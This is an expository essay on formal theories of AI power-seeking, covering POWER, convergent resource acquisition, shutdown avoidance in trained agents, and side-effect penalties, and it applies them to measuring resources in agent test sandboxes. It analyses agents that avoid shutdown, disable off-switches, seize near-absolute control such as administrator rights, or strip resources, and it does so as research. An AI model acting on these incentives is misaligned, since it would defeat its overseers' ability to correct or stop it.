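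### Why the average and the majority can disagree

Actions that lead to states with more POWER are not necessarily the ones that most goals favour. Turner and colleagues give a small counterexample in an appendix titled "Seeking POWER can be a detour".

The agent can go north, which keeps three permanent states within reach, or northeast, which keeps only two of them. If rewards are drawn uniformly and γ approaches 1, the northern state has a POWER of 3/4, the expected best of three draws, and the northeastern state has a POWER of 2/3. Going north therefore leaves the agent with more POWER, but it is optimal for only a third of goals, while going northeast is optimal for the rest.

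The extra state is the best of the three for one goal in three, and an agent with such a goal must go north to reach it. These goals account for the entire difference in POWER, 3/4 − 2/3 = 1/12, so they gain an average of 1/4 per step, forever. For the remaining goals, the agent can also reach the best state by going northeast, and the northern route is a detour. The loss from the detour is limited and disappears from a long-run average. So most goals lose a little by going north, while a minority gain a great deal. Turner and colleagues describe this as the difference between a mean and a median. POWER depends on mean optimal value, whereas an action is optimal for more than half of goals only if its advantage is positive for the median goal.

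The same thing happens in the room with the boxes if three are unlocked, one is locked, and the key disappears after turn 1. An agent that knows its goal loses 0.1 by fetching the key for three of the four goals and gains 0.9 for the fourth. Fetching is the best next action for only a quarter of goals, but its average worth is (0.9 − 0.3)/4 = 0.15. The opposite can also happen. Suppose three boxes are locked, the key stays, and the one unlocked box seals permanently after turn 1. Fetching the key on turn 1 then gains 0.09 for three goals and loses the whole reward of 1 for the other, so it is best for three quarters of goals but has an average worth of about −0.18.

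These effects also occur when the agent is impatient. Turner and colleagues give another example with γ at 0.12, where one action leaves the agent with no further choices and the other leaves it with one. For one distribution that favours high rewards, the first action is optimal for about 91% of goals, even though it leads to the state with less POWER.

The average and the majority tend to agree at some forks. Turner and colleagues consider two actions that lead to separate sets of long-run outcomes, where one set contains a copy of the other plus additional outcomes. For a sufficiently patient agent, the action leading to the larger set tends both to bring more POWER and to be optimal more often. They think such forks are reasonably common in environments with irreversible actions. But picking up a resource is usually not such a fork. An agent with the key can still open the unlocked boxes,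 so the outcomes it can reach with and without the key overlap, as they do in the detour. A tester therefore can't assume that most agents should take a resource with a high average worth, and has to compute both the average and the majority.

### A formal model of acquiring resources

Turner and colleagues' environments have states that offer more or fewer options, but no separate category of resources. Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) model resources explicitly in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*. They divide the agent's universe into regions, each with its own state. At every time step the agent acts in every region, and each action changes only that region's state. The agent's utility is the sum of one term per region, and each term depends only on that region's final state.

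The regions affect one another only through the agent's pool of resources. At each step, the agent divides some or all of the pool among the regions, and anything it doesn't allocate stays in the pool. The resources it allocates to a region determine which actions it can take there, and the action it takes determines which resources it gets back. An action may consume resources, return them or produce new ones. The agent can always halt in a region, which requires no resources. Resources in this model can also be non-physical, such as a technology that lets the agent turn some resources into others.

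Benson-Tilsen and Soares then ask when an agent will extract resources from a region whose state it doesn't care about. They call a plan for a region a "cheap lunch" if it produces something new and every step returns at least the resources it used. Their informal example is building solar panels, which eventually generate as much energy as it took to make them. A "free lunch" needs no resources even to start.

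If a cheap lunch uses only resources that an optimal strategy leaves idle, some optimal strategy takes it. This result is weak because other optimal strategies may take nothing from the region. Benson-Tilsen and Soares need a further condition to show that every optimal strategy extracts resources. Let $u$ be the highest utility the agent can get from the other regions without any resources from this one. Suppose some plan for the other regions has utility $U$, and the cheap lunch supplies what the plan needs in time, without using anything the plan requires elsewhere. If $U > u$, every optimal strategy takes resources from the region.

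We can separate the four goals by applying these results to the key, treating the hook as a region of its own. For an unlocked box, $u$ is already 1 and the key can't improve on it, so an optimal agent may fetch the key or leave it. For a locked box, $u$ is 0 and $U$ is 1, so an optimal agent must fetch it. The difference $U - u$ is the resource's worth for that goal, and an optimal agent must acquire the resource when this difference is positive.

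A further theorem amounts to a break-even cost. Suppose the agent does care about the region, but the best and worst states of the region differ by at most $\Delta u$ in its utility. Every optimal strategy still takes the resources if

$$U - u > \Delta u.$$

An agent that would lose 0.3 by leaving the hook empty still fetches the key for a locked box, because the key is worth 1. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, since extracting the resources may do much less damage than $\Delta u$ allows for.

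Benson-Tilsen and Soares illustrate the model with a "Bit Universe", in which each region is a row of cells containing 0, 1 or a permanently disordered mark. The agent can burn a 0 or a 1, which disorders the cell and yields one unit of energy, and it can use one unit to change a 0 into a 1 or a 1 into a 0. Its utility is the number of 1s, weighted by region. If it gives one region a weight of zero, and the other regions start with at least as many 0s as that region has cells, every optimal strategy burns all of the region's cells or all but one, because two unburned cells would always be enough to gain one more 1 in another region.

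The worth of a unit of energy in this universe depends on where else the agent could get one. Say there is a 1 in a region with weight 1 and a 0 in a region with weight 3. Burning the 1 to convert the 0 raises utility from 1 to 3. Now add another 0 in a region with weight 2. The agent can burn that 0 instead and keep the original 1, for a total utility of 4. Burning the 1 was worth 2 more than the best alternative before, and it is now worth 1 less, because the best alternative has risen from 1 to 4.

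Benson-Tilsen and Soares say that their theorems are not mathematically difficult and will seem trivial to anyone who already finds Omohundro's argument obvious. Critics have questioned how much follows from them. Tarsney objects that the model makes substantial assumptions about regions and how resources generate more resources, so it gives only limited support to a claim about a wide range of situations. Thorstad goes further in *What power seeking theorems do not show* and argues that such theorems offer no strong support for worries about catastrophic risk from AI. The restriction to one type of environment matters less to a tester, who can check whether the assumptions hold in a particular sandbox.

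Two of these assumptions often won't hold. The first is that utility depends only on the final state, so delay does not reduce it. The second is that the agent acts in every region at once, so taking resources from one region never postpones work in another. Benson-Tilsen and Soares rely on both when they argue that a powerful AI system indifferent to humans would not leave Earth alone merely because space holds more energy. In their model, the agent would collect the energy in space and strip Earth as well, unless stripping Earth used more resources than it yielded. They consider such a loss unlikely because each square metre of land receives around ten million joules of sunlight a day.

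An agent that issues one command at a time, however, can't fetch two things at once, so a richer source elsewhere is a reason to leave the poorer one, at least for now. The agent in the room takes one action per turn, and fetching the key hurts for two of the four goals. If it could fetch the key and open an unlocked box on the same turn, the loss of 0.1 would disappear and fetching the key would never hurt.

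## Which goals to average over

The figures for the two rooms and the four boxes depend on the choice of goals. In the rooms, every state's reward was an independent random number, and in the room with the key, every box was equally likely to be the target. Other choices can reverse the results, as Turner and colleagues themselves point out with a distribution that favours shutdown. In the environment with a dead end and two rooms, we could average over a single goal that gives a reward of 1 for every step the agent spends in the dead end and 0 for every step elsewhere. The dead end would then have a POWER of 1, the highest possible score, and the right room, from which the agent can never reach the dead end, would have a POWER of 0.

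A minority of such goals is enough to have this effect. Suppose a share $p$ of goals reward only shutdown and the rest have evenly drawn rewards, as before. The dead end's POWER is then $p+\tfrac12(1-p)$ and the right room's is $\tfrac23(1-p)$, so the dead end has more POWER once $p$ is above 1/7. Goals that reward stopping are also plausible, since developers want many agents to stop when the job is done.

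### Splitting one state into several

The description of the environment can change the average too. Suppose an agent chooses between two doors, each leading to one permanent state. If rewards are drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, each state averages 1/2. Now suppose the programmer adds a lamp behind the left door, which the agent can set to red or green on entering and which affects nothing else. The left door now leads to two permanent states, each with its own random reward, and the agent can pick the better one. The expected best of two draws is 2/3, so the left door looks more powerful than the right. A third lamp colour raises the figure to 3/4, and a million colours raise it almost to 1. These fractions are also the shares of goals for which a patient agent should choose the left door.

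The distortion comes from drawing separate rewards for states that differ only in the lamp's colour. If those states shared the same reward, the left door would still average 1/2, however many colours there were.

A commenter called ofer raised this kind of objection with Turner, who quotes it in *MDP models are determined by the agent architecture and the environmental dynamics*: without a well-chosen reward distribution, POWER depends on arbitrary design choices. *MDPs are not subjective* considers the extreme case where the description unrolls the environment into a tree. This happens if the state includes a log of every action so far, because no two histories then lead to the same state. If every state also offers the same number of actions, independent rewards give every state the same POWER. This includes dead ends, as long as the log keeps recording the agent's ineffective key presses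 there. Many language model agents work from a transcript of everything they have done, so a tester could easily build such a description by accident.

Turner once accepted the objection but now rejects it, arguing that the agent's implementation and the task's dynamics together determine the model. That may determine which states exist, but it doesn't justify drawing their rewards independently. In a file system that stamps each file with the time of its last change, two folders saved a second apart are in different states. Hardly any task depends on that difference, yet drawing rewards independently gives a lot of weight to goals that depend only on it.

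### Asking whether most permutations agree

Turner and colleagues try to avoid choosing a distribution over goals. They instead compare each distribution with its own rearrangements. A goal in their setting is a list of rewards, one per state, and permuting it reassigns the same numbers among the states. The orbit of a goal is the set of all goals produced this way, and a distribution over goals has an orbit too. One state has more POWER than another for "most" distributions, in their sense, if in every orbit at least as many members favour the first state as favour the second, with ties counting for neither.

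The goal that rewards only the dead end has an orbit of eight goals, because the single reward of 1 can go to any of the eight states. One of these goals favours the dead end over the lower state of the right room. Two favour the right room, since the agent can settle in either of its states. The other five are ties, because they reward states that the agent can't reach from either position. Twice as many goals therefore favour the right room as favour the dead end, even though the orbit began with a goal chosen to favour shutdown.

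The general argument relies on a symmetry in the environment. From the lower state of either room, the agent can stay where it is or go back and forth between the room's two states. In the right room, it can also settle in the upper state. Swapping the two left states with the two right states turns every course open to the agent in the left room into one open to it in the right room. In such a case, Turner and colleagues say that the right room's options contain a copy of the left room's.

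Now take any goal $R$ for which the left room is better, and let $\phi R$ be the same goal after the swap. Then

$$V^*_{\phi R}(\text{left}) \;\le\; V^*_R(\text{right}) \;<\; V^*_R(\text{left}) \;\le\; V^*_{\phi R}(\text{right}).$$

The first inequality holds because anything an agent can do in the left room under the swapped goal has a counterpart in the right room under the original goal. The middle one is the assumption that $R$ favours the left room. The last one holds because an agent in the right room can copy whatever worked in the left room and collect the same rewards, which the swap has moved there. The swap therefore turns every goal that favours the left room into a goal that favours the right room, and no two goals turn into the same one. In every orbit, at least as many goals favour the right room as favour the left. Turner and colleagues prove the corresponding result for POWER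 and whole distributions, at every discount factor. They also show that the copy need not include courses of action that are never the single best for any goal.

If every state's reward comes independently from the same distribution, permuting the states leaves the overall distribution unchanged. The orbit then has only one member, and that member cannot favour the left room. No other distribution of this kind would therefore reverse the earlier ranking of the dead end, the left room and the right room, which used rewards drawn evenly between 0 and 1. For other distributions, the results only compare two positions at a time. The left room may rank above the dead end under most members of an orbit, and the right room above the left under most members, even if the whole order doesn't hold under most of them.

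Turner and Tadepalli strengthened the count in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022). If $n$ different permutations each turn every goal that favours option A into a goal that favours option B, and no two of the resulting goals coincide, then at least $n$ times as many goals in each orbit favour B as favour A. With one shutdown state and ten other states where the agent could settle, ten such swaps give the ten goals out of eleven mentioned earlier. They also showed that the agent doesn't have to be optimal, only what they call retargetable, meaning that changing its goal can redirect its choices in this way.

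The symmetry has to be exact, and Turner and colleagues concede that this is hard to satisfy if the result is to hold at every discount factor. Suppose a move between the two states of the right room fails one time in a hundred. The agent can't go back and forth there exactly as it can in the left room, so the right room no longer contains a copy of the left one, although its advantage has barely changed. The requirement is easier to meet for very patient agents, because only the long-run outcomes have to match. In the video game Pac-Man, for example, a player who runs into a ghost ends in a single "game over" state, while a player who survives can reach thousands of lasting outcomes. Most permutations of any score function, even one that looks nothing like the game's real one, therefore favour staying alive.

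Averaging over permutations still doesn't solve the problem of split states. With three lamp colours behind the left door, the left side contains a copy of the right side, and three quarters of the permutations of any goal with four different rewards favour the left.

Counting over orbits doesn't remove the need to say which goals are likely. In a footnote, Turner and colleagues say that "most" counts every member of an orbit equally, although in practice people may be likelier to specify some members than others. AI designers usually try to specify a good reward function, and a random rearrangement of one is seldom something anyone would write. Permuting the rewards for sorting invoices, for example, typically produces a function that rewards arbitrary outcomes, such as filing March invoices under July. Turner and colleagues reply that it may still be hard to find the members of an orbit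 that don't reward harmful power-seeking. That may be true, but it is a claim about the difficulty of designing reward functions, which the count doesn't support.

*The Veto Variable* (2026) reports the philosopher Gallow's related argument that randomly chosen desires only bias an agent toward certain choices, and that this bias depends on how one specifies the distribution of desires. Like the share of goals for which an action is best, the count leaves out how much is at stake for each goal, so it can't be used to calculate a break-even cost.

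### What follows from knowing almost nothing about the goal

Tarsney asks what can be shown under weaker assumptions. In this framework, an agent moves through a finite tree of choices and chance events until it reaches one of at least three final outcomes. Its goal gives each outcome a utility between 0 and 1, and the agent maximises expected utility. There is no discounting and no reward before the final outcome.

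Tarsney calls a goal randomly generated if it comes from a distribution that meets three conditions. The distribution must be symmetric, meaning that swapping utilities between outcomes never makes a goal more or less likely. It must be regular, meaning that it rules out no region of possible goals. And it must give zero probability to goals that assign every outcome the same utility, since an agent with such a goal wouldn't care what happened. The conditions don't require the utilities to be independent of one another or evenly spread.

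From any position, the agent's possible strategies give it a set of lotteries (probability distributions over final outcomes) to choose from. Tarsney defines four ways one position can confer more power than another, and proves what each implies for an agent that has a randomly generated goal and must choose between the two positions.

| Position A confers more power than B if | The agent |
|---|---|
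| A offers every lottery that B offers, and others too (inclusion) | is more likely to choose A |
| B's lotteries all lie strictly inside A's range (interiority) | almost certainly chooses A |
| A offers a relabelled copy of B's lotteries, and others too (permuted inclusion) | is at least as likely to choose A |
| A relabelled copy of B's lotteries lies strictly inside A's range (permuted interiority) | is more likely to choose A |

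"Strictly inside" means that the agent could have any lottery in A that it could have in B, and could also shift a little probability between outcomes in any direction. Money, energy or computing power might have this effect if they improve the agent's chances at whatever it tries, though Tarsney admits that this involves a good deal of idealisation. An agent that cares about the outcome at all would accept some small risk to gain the stronger position, so the resource has positive value for practically every goal. Under plain inclusion, some agents would accept a small risk and others none. Tarsney doesn't expect real choices to meet either condition often, because most actions close off something that the alternative leaves open.

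Relabelling outcomes makes more positions comparable but weakens the conclusion. Suppose that going up gives an agent outcomes 1, 2 and 3 with probabilities (1/2, 1/3, 1/6), while going down lets it choose between (1/3, 1/2, 1/6) and (1/6, 2/3, 1/6). Swapping the labels of outcomes 1 and 2 turns the upper lottery into the first lower one, so going down offers a copy of the upper option plus another lottery. But the extra lottery is useful only to agents that prefer outcome 2 to outcome 1, and they would have gone down anyway. Agents that prefer outcome 1 still go up, and symmetry makes the two groups equally large.

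All four definitions leave many positions unranked, and Tarsney proves that no definition could rank every pair and still predict which position the agent is more likely to choose. The proof compares two positions that offer different kinds of control over ten possible outcomes. In the first, the agent can rule out any one outcome, which leaves the other nine with a probability of 1/9 each. In the second, the agent can raise the probability of any one outcome to 3/12, which leaves the others at 1/12 each.

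For an agent that is easy to please, nine outcomes are worth 1 and one is worth 0. The safeguard lets it rule out the bad outcome and be sure of 1, while the booster gives it an expected value of 11/12, or about 0.92. For an agent that is hard to please, one outcome is worth 1 and the rest 0, so it gets an expected 1/9 from the safeguard and 1/4 from the booster. A distribution containing only one of these types is symmetric, and distributions that also meet the regularity condition can come arbitrarily close to it. So even if we have no idea which outcomes an agent prefers, the position it will probably choose depends on what kind of goal it has.

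Averaging over a distribution of goals always ranks the safeguard and the booster, but the ranking depends on which distribution is used. If the ten utilities are drawn independently and uniformly, the safeguard averages 0.545 and the booster 0.568. In a mixture of the two types above, the safeguard has the higher average once more than five eighths of the agents are easy to please. A tester will find safeguards valuable if the tasks have many acceptable results and one disaster, but boosters will look better in the same sandbox if the tasks have only one correct result.

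Tarsney's exception is absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No other position can be better for any goal, so the tester doesn't need a goal distribution. Nearly absolute power is nearly as attractive, because expected utility changes continuously as the available lotteries change. An agent might still decline it if its prospects were already very good or if the attempt required large sacrifices. In a sandbox, administrator rights over every file, account and process might come close to absolute power and would be useful for almost any list of goals. Tarsney expects the theory to predict much less about agents in a world of many competing powers, where none can hope for near-absolute control. It also predicts less about small gains, such as a few more cloud credits.

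### Keeping only goals that fit the training

One can use evidence about how the agent came to have its goal instead of treating all goals alike. In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, Krakovna and Kramar (2023) consider only reward functions under which everything the agent did in training was optimal, which they call the training-compatible goal set. Their example is CoinRun, a video game in which an agent earns a reward for reaching a coin. During training the coin was always at the end of the level, so the agent's behaviour fitted both the goal of reaching the coin and that of reaching the end. When researchers put the coin elsewhere, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

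Krakovna and Kramar assume that training gives the agent a goal drawn uniformly from this set. They then put the agent in a new situation, where it can shut down or carry on. Training never covered the states it can reach from there, so permuting their rewards doesn't contradict anything the agent did in training. If shutting down is optimal for some compatible goal, swapping the reward of the shutdown state with that of a state the agent can revisit indefinitely gives another compatible goal. In their model, the agent collects the shutdown state's reward only once but can collect the other state's reward repeatedly, so if it is patient enough, shutting down is no longer optimal after the swap. With $n$ such states there are $n$ different swaps, and by Turner and Tadepalli's theorem at least $n/(n+1)$ of the compatible goals lead the agent to avoid shutdown.

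The number of states that qualify depends on the discount factor γ. A state qualifies if the discounted number of visits the agent can expect to make to it is more than 1. At γ = 0.9, a state where the agent can stay indefinitely qualifies if the agent can reach it within 22 steps. As γ approaches 1, every state that the agent can reach and revisit qualifies.

The proof requires that the agent can't get back from the new situation to any state it saw in training, and that no reward is negative. The even draw from the compatible set is a more doubtful assumption. Training doesn't constrain the unseen states, so the result for them is the same count of permutations as before, and it faces the same objection that some permutations are far more likely than others. CoinRun suggests that trained goals follow recognisable features, such as the coin or the end of the level, and keep following them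 in new situations. An agent with a goal like that doesn't have a separate, arbitrary reward for every unseen state. If only a few features are plausible, the tester should count those, and the proportion that favours avoiding shutdown could be much higher or lower than $n/(n+1)$.

The filter is still useful if goals aren't drawn evenly. A tester can drop goals that conflict with what an agent has reliably done before, and keep those that fit its behavior on earlier tasks equally well. An agent that has always sorted invoices within its budget might care about sorted invoices, low spending, or both. The spare credits in the shared pool can be worth very different amounts under these goals.

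### Counting the goals an agent can reach

Jobst Heitzig of the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research and the independent researcher Ram Potham wanted a measure of human power that an AI system could be told to protect. Their formula also works for an artificial agent. Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, define a goal as an event to bring about, represented by the set of states in which it has happened. A follow-up, Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, derives the formula from explicit axioms. If $C_g(s)$ is the person's capability to attain goal $g$ from state $s$, their power in bits is

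$$I(s) = \log_2 \sum_{g\in\mathcal G} C_g(s)^{\zeta}, \qquad \zeta = 2.$$

Here $\mathcal G$ is the set of possible goals. Capability is the probability of reaching the goal, and in the 2026 version each step of delay multiplies it by a discount factor. Because goals are events, every capability lies between 0 and 1 and means the same thing for everyone, so no goal with enormous rewards can dominate the total. To avoid counting the same success twice, the 2025 paper requires that the person can't get from one state that fulfils a goal to another that does, and the 2026 version stops counting once the goal has happened.

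Four requirements on how goals combine imply that the total is a sum of separate terms, one for each goal. All goals must count alike, and a higher capability for any of them must raise the total. If two positions give the same capability for some goal, the comparison between them must not depend on how high that capability is. Adding a goal that the person cannot reach must make no difference.

The exponent ζ expresses a preference for reliability. For someone who can choose between two certain outcomes, the sum is 2, or 1 bit. Someone who can choose between two coin tosses can pursue four outcomes, each with a probability of 1/2. With ζ = 1, the sum is also 2, but with ζ = 2 it is 4 × 1/4 = 1, or 0 bits. Heitzig and Potham regard the first person as more powerful, so they require ζ to be above 1. They use a power of the capability so that reducing all capabilities by the same factor never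 changes which of two positions ranks higher.

Heitzig and Potham use symmetry to justify setting ζ to exactly 2. Suppose there are $k$ possible outcomes and each is a goal. A person who can bring about any of them for certain has $\log_2 k$ bits of power. If one outcome happens whatever the person does, the sum is 1 and the power is 0. If chance alone picks among the outcomes with equal probability, the power is $(1-\zeta)\log_2 k$. When ζ = 2, this equals $-\log_2 k$, which is as far below zero as full control is above it. They call 2 a natural choice, but the justification for it is weaker than the one for requiring ζ to be above 1.

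The logarithm makes power additive across unrelated settings. If a person acts in two such settings and each goal combines one goal from each, the capabilities multiply, and so do their sums. Taking logarithms turns that product into a sum of bits. It also brings the measure close to empowerment, which is measured in bits but uses no explicit goals.

Capabilities come from a model of how people actually behave, so extra options can reduce power. Suppose a person choosing from a menu of $k$ options picks the intended one with weight $e^{\beta}$, against a weight of 1 for each of the others. Power is highest at about $(e^{\beta}-1)/(\zeta-1)$ options. With β = 3 and ζ = 2, it peaks at 2.4 bits with 19 options. Five options give 1.8 bits, and a hundred give only 1.5 because the person often picks the wrong one. POWER assumes optimal choices, so it would be highest for the longest menu.

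Heitzig and Potham tested the 2025 version in a small grid world where a locked door separated a person from part of the grid. Every open cell was a possible goal for the person, and a robot learned to increase the person's power without knowing which cell they wanted. In all five training runs, the robot fetched the key, unlocked the door and moved out of the way.

The formula can also measure the key's value in the room with four boxes, if we count only four goals, one for opening each box. If the caretaker removes the key after turn 1, an agent with the key can attain four goals and an agent without it can attain two, so the key is worth $\log_2 4 - \log_2 2 = 1$ bit. If the key stays on its hook, an agent without it can still open the locked boxes a turn later, with capabilities lower by a factor of 0.9. The sum without the key is $2 + 2\times 0.9^2 = 3.62$, so the key is worth about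 0.14 bits.

However, a gain in bits doesn't show how much an agent should give up for a resource. A resource that doubles the number of attainable goals adds one bit whether it raises the number from two to four or from 100 to 200. The measure can also rank positions differently from expected success. Suppose there are twenty equally likely goals. A position that gives a 10% chance at each of them has an expected success rate of 10% and a power of −2.3 bits. A position that guarantees one goal and rules out the rest has an expected success rate of only 5%, but a power of 0 bits. An agent that doesn't yet know its goal should choose the first position, even though the second has more power. Favoring reliability may suit a measure of what people should be able to count on, but it makes the formula a poor guide to how much an agent should give up for a resource.

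Heitzig and Potham warn in an appendix that including many more variants of some goals than of others distorts the result. Suppose someone lists one of the unlocked boxes seven times, once for each day on which the agent might open it, and the agent can attain every variant. With a key that disappears, there are ten attainable goals with the key and eight without it, so the key's worth drops from 1 bit to 0.32. If the seven variants belong to a locked box instead, the key's worth rises from 1 bit to 2.32.

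The appendix suggests making every state a goal, so that nobody has to draw up a list. But this brings back the lamp-colour problem, because a more detailed description of the same world contains more goals. The 2025 paper rejected single-state goals partly because they work poorly when someone refines the model. Heitzig and Potham also mention replacing the plain sum with an average weighted by how likely each goal is, which would correct for duplicates if the weights were right.

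### Choosing and reporting a list

The designer of a sandbox usually knows much more than these theories assume, including which jobs the simulated office, shop or market can present and roughly how often each would come up in real use. A weighted list of realistic tasks is therefore a better starting point than random rewards. It also deals with split states, because the designer can merge any states that no task on the list distinguishes. The weights should apply to types of task, so that fifty variants of one invoice job don't dominate the average.

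A list of ordinary office jobs shows whether a resource helps with work that people would assign. The instrumental convergence thesis also covers goals that nobody assigned, which this list leaves out. A designer can cover these with a second list of goals that would have produced the same behaviour in the agent's earlier tasks, such as keeping spending low or finishing as early as possible. The second list will be more speculative, so its results should be kept separate from those of the first.

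The worth of the resource should be reported for each task as well as on average. Suppose the agent knows its task and can start at once. Then $W_R$ for each task doesn't depend on the weights, and the average for any new set of weights follows from the same figures without solving the environment again. For the key, $W_R$ was −0.1 for an unlocked box, and for a locked box it was 0.09 if the key stays and 0.9 if it disappears. If $w$ is the share of tasks that involve a locked box, the average worth of fetching the key is

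$$0.19\,w - 0.1 \ \text{ if the key stays,} \qquad w - 0.1 \ \text{ if it disappears.}$$

If the key disappears, fetching it is worthwhile on average when more than a tenth of the tasks need it, so most reasonable lists of tasks will give the same answer. If the key stays, more than about 53% of the tasks must need it. The average gain from fetching the key is −0.005 when two of four boxes are locked and +0.014 when three of five are, so adding a single task to the list reverses the answer.

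Some conclusions hold for any list made from these tasks. For example, fetching the staying key on turn 1 at a surcharge of 0.3 is a mistake whatever the weights, unless the agent is pursuing a goal that isn't on the list.

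## Attainable-utility measures

A tester with a list of goals can score a single action by how much it changes what the agent could achieve for each goal. Researchers first computed such scores to keep agents from doing damage. Suppose a factory's engineers reward a robot for assembling widgets but forget to penalise it for breaking equipment. They can correct the reward later, but the equipment stays broken. In *Conservative Agency*, Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019) proposed attainable utility preservation (AUP), which discourages an agent from changing how well it could do at other goals. They reasoned that an agent that remains able to pursue many arbitrary goals will probably also remain able to pursue the goal its designers should have given it.

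### The penalty

The designer picks $n$ auxiliary goals, $R_1$ to $R_n$, and designates one action, written ∅, as doing nothing. For each auxiliary goal, AUP compares two values. One is the value of taking action $a$ now and then acting optimally for that goal, and the other is the value of doing nothing for one step and then acting optimally for it. The agent's reward becomes

$$R_{\text{AUP}}(s,a) = R(s,a) - \frac{\lambda}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl|\,Q^*_{R_i}(s,a) - Q^*_{R_i}(s,\varnothing)\,\bigr|,$$

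where $R$ is the assigned goal and λ sets how heavily the penalty counts.

In the room with two unlocked boxes, two locked ones and a key that the caretaker removes after turn 1, each of the four auxiliary goals is to open one of the boxes, and doing nothing means waiting a turn. As before, fetching the key is worth 0.9 for every box, while waiting is worth 0.9 for an unlocked box and nothing for a locked one, so the four differences average 0.45. Fetching the key earns no reward in itself, so with λ = 1 the agent's reward for that turn is −0.45.

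Now suppose the agent's job is to open one of the locked boxes. Opening it on turn 2 brings a reward of 1 and a small penalty of 0.025λ, because opening the box now instead of a turn later changes one of the four values by 0.1. Fetching the key and opening the box is therefore worth

$$-0.45\lambda + 0.9\,(1 - 0.025\lambda) = 0.9 - 0.4725\lambda.$$

The agent fetches the key if λ is below about 1.9 and otherwise does nothing. So an agent under AUP can still acquire things, but it receives a larger penalty for actions that change more.

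The original version divides the summed differences by the total value of doing nothing instead of by $n$. In this example both totals are 1.8, so the penalty is 1, which means the key adds as much attainable utility as the agent would have had without it. Multiplying all the auxiliary rewards by the same factor doesn't change this ratio, so it is convenient for comparing sandboxes, but a tester can't read a break-even cost from it.

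### Gains and losses

Turner and colleagues used absolute differences so that the penalty would cover gains in attainable utility as well as losses. In one of their test levels, the agent will be shut down after two turns unless it disables an off-switch. An agent that has been shut down can't pursue anything, so disabling the switch raises its attainable utility for almost every auxiliary goal. A penalty on losses alone wouldn't apply to those gains.

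A measure of what a resource is worth has to distinguish gains from losses. The table compares three ways of averaging the same four differences. In its last row, the room has no key but has a lever that works only on turn 1. Pulling the lever unlocks the two locked boxes and permanently locks the other two.

| Action on turn 1, compared with waiting | Change for each unlocked box | Change for each locked box | Absolute average (AUP) | Losses only | Signed average |
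|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fetch a key that stays on its hook | 0 | +0.09 | 0.045 | 0 | +0.045 |
| Fetch a key that disappears after turn 1 | 0 | +0.9 | 0.45 | 0 | +0.45 |
| Destroy a key that would have stayed | 0 | −0.81 | 0.405 | 0.405 | −0.405 |
| Pull the lever | −0.9 | +0.9 | 0.9 | 0.45 | 0 |

Attainable utility preservation (AUP) penalises an agent almost as much for destroying a key as for fetching one that is about to disappear. It penalises pulling the lever most, although doing so leaves the agent no better or worse placed on average. If AUP averaged signed changes instead of absolute ones, its value for fetching the key would be the gain in average optimal value, $G$.

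Turner proves that the absolute version of the penalty is never smaller than the size of the signed average. A penalty near zero therefore shows that the resource has little average worth compared with waiting, though a large one shows only that the action changed something.

In *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*, Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli (2022) removed the absolute value from the agents' reward in two small grid worlds and found that the agents behaved exactly as before. This is surprising because the signed formula, taken literally, rewards an agent for losing attainable utility. The result also means that an agent's good behaviour under a penalty is weak evidence that the penalty measures the right thing.

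### Relative reachability

AUP built on an earlier measure, relative reachability, which uses states instead of reward functions. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, define the reachability of a state $x$ from the present state $s$ as the highest expected value of $\gamma^N$ that any policy can achieve, where $N$ is the number of steps it takes to get there. The penalty is the average loss of reachability compared with a baseline state $s'$:

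$$d(s;s') = \frac{1}{|\mathcal S|}\sum_{x\in\mathcal S}\max\bigl(\text{Reach}(s';x)-\text{Reach}(s;x),\,0\bigr)$$

Relative reachability and attainable utility preservation (AUP) are meant to give a penalty that grows with the damage. Earlier methods checked only whether the agent could return to a reference state, so breaking one vase received the same penalty as breaking a hundred. In one level, the agent had to push a crate out of its way, and every push was irreversible. Agents with the earlier penalties took the shortest route and jammed the crate in a corner, while agents with relative reachability or AUP pushed it somewhere less harmful.

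Krakovna and colleagues show that the two measures belong to one family. To define a measure in this family, one chooses the sources of value, a weight for each source, and a function to apply to each difference in value. Relative reachability uses all states, weights them equally, and counts only losses. AUP uses a set of reward functions, weights them equally, and takes absolute differences. For a resource meter, a tester can use the list of realistic tasks, weight each by how often it comes up, and leave the differences unchanged.

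Relative reachability is a poor measure of whether acquiring resources pays. Because it counts only losses, it gives zero to any acquisition that opens new possibilities without closing old ones, as the table shows for both keys. It weights all states equally, so it has the lamp-colour problem. It also ignores how much reward an agent loses along a route, as Krakovna and colleagues point out. If a trading licence halved an agent's fees without letting it reach anything sooner, the licence would have no value on this measure.

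A later method, from *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020), initially counts gains. It rewards an agent for the average value it could obtain on possible future tasks, each of which is to reach some state. This gives the agent a reason to interfere with events around it. If a person is about to eat some food, every future task involving the food will become impossible, so the agent has an incentive to take the food away. A correction removes this incentive by giving no credit for doing better than a baseline policy would have done. In deterministic environments, the corrected method is equivalent to relative reachability. The uncorrected version is more useful to a tester, who wants to measure the agent's incentive to take the food.

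### What counts as doing nothing

The differences depend on what the agent's action is compared with. Turner and colleagues consider three baselines. The first is the state in which the episode started, which makes an agent resist changes that would have happened anyway, such as a clock's hands moving. The second is the state the world would be in if the agent had never acted, which can make an agent undo its own work. For example, a robot rewarded for rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt may collect the reward and then put the vase back to be smashed, because the vase would have broken if the robot had done nothing. They chose the third, stepwise inaction, which compares each action with doing nothing at that moment.

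Stepwise inaction measures what the agent gains by acting now instead of a turn later, which can be much less than what it gains by acting at all. In the off-switch level, suppose an auxiliary goal gives a reward of 1 for every step the agent stays on. Disabling the switch at once has a value of $1/(1-\gamma)$, or 250 at γ = 0.996, and waiting a step before disabling it has a value of 249. The measured difference is 1, although an agent that never disables the switch loses nearly all of that value. Turner and colleagues therefore used a model of the environment to compare the action followed by several idle steps with idleness throughout.

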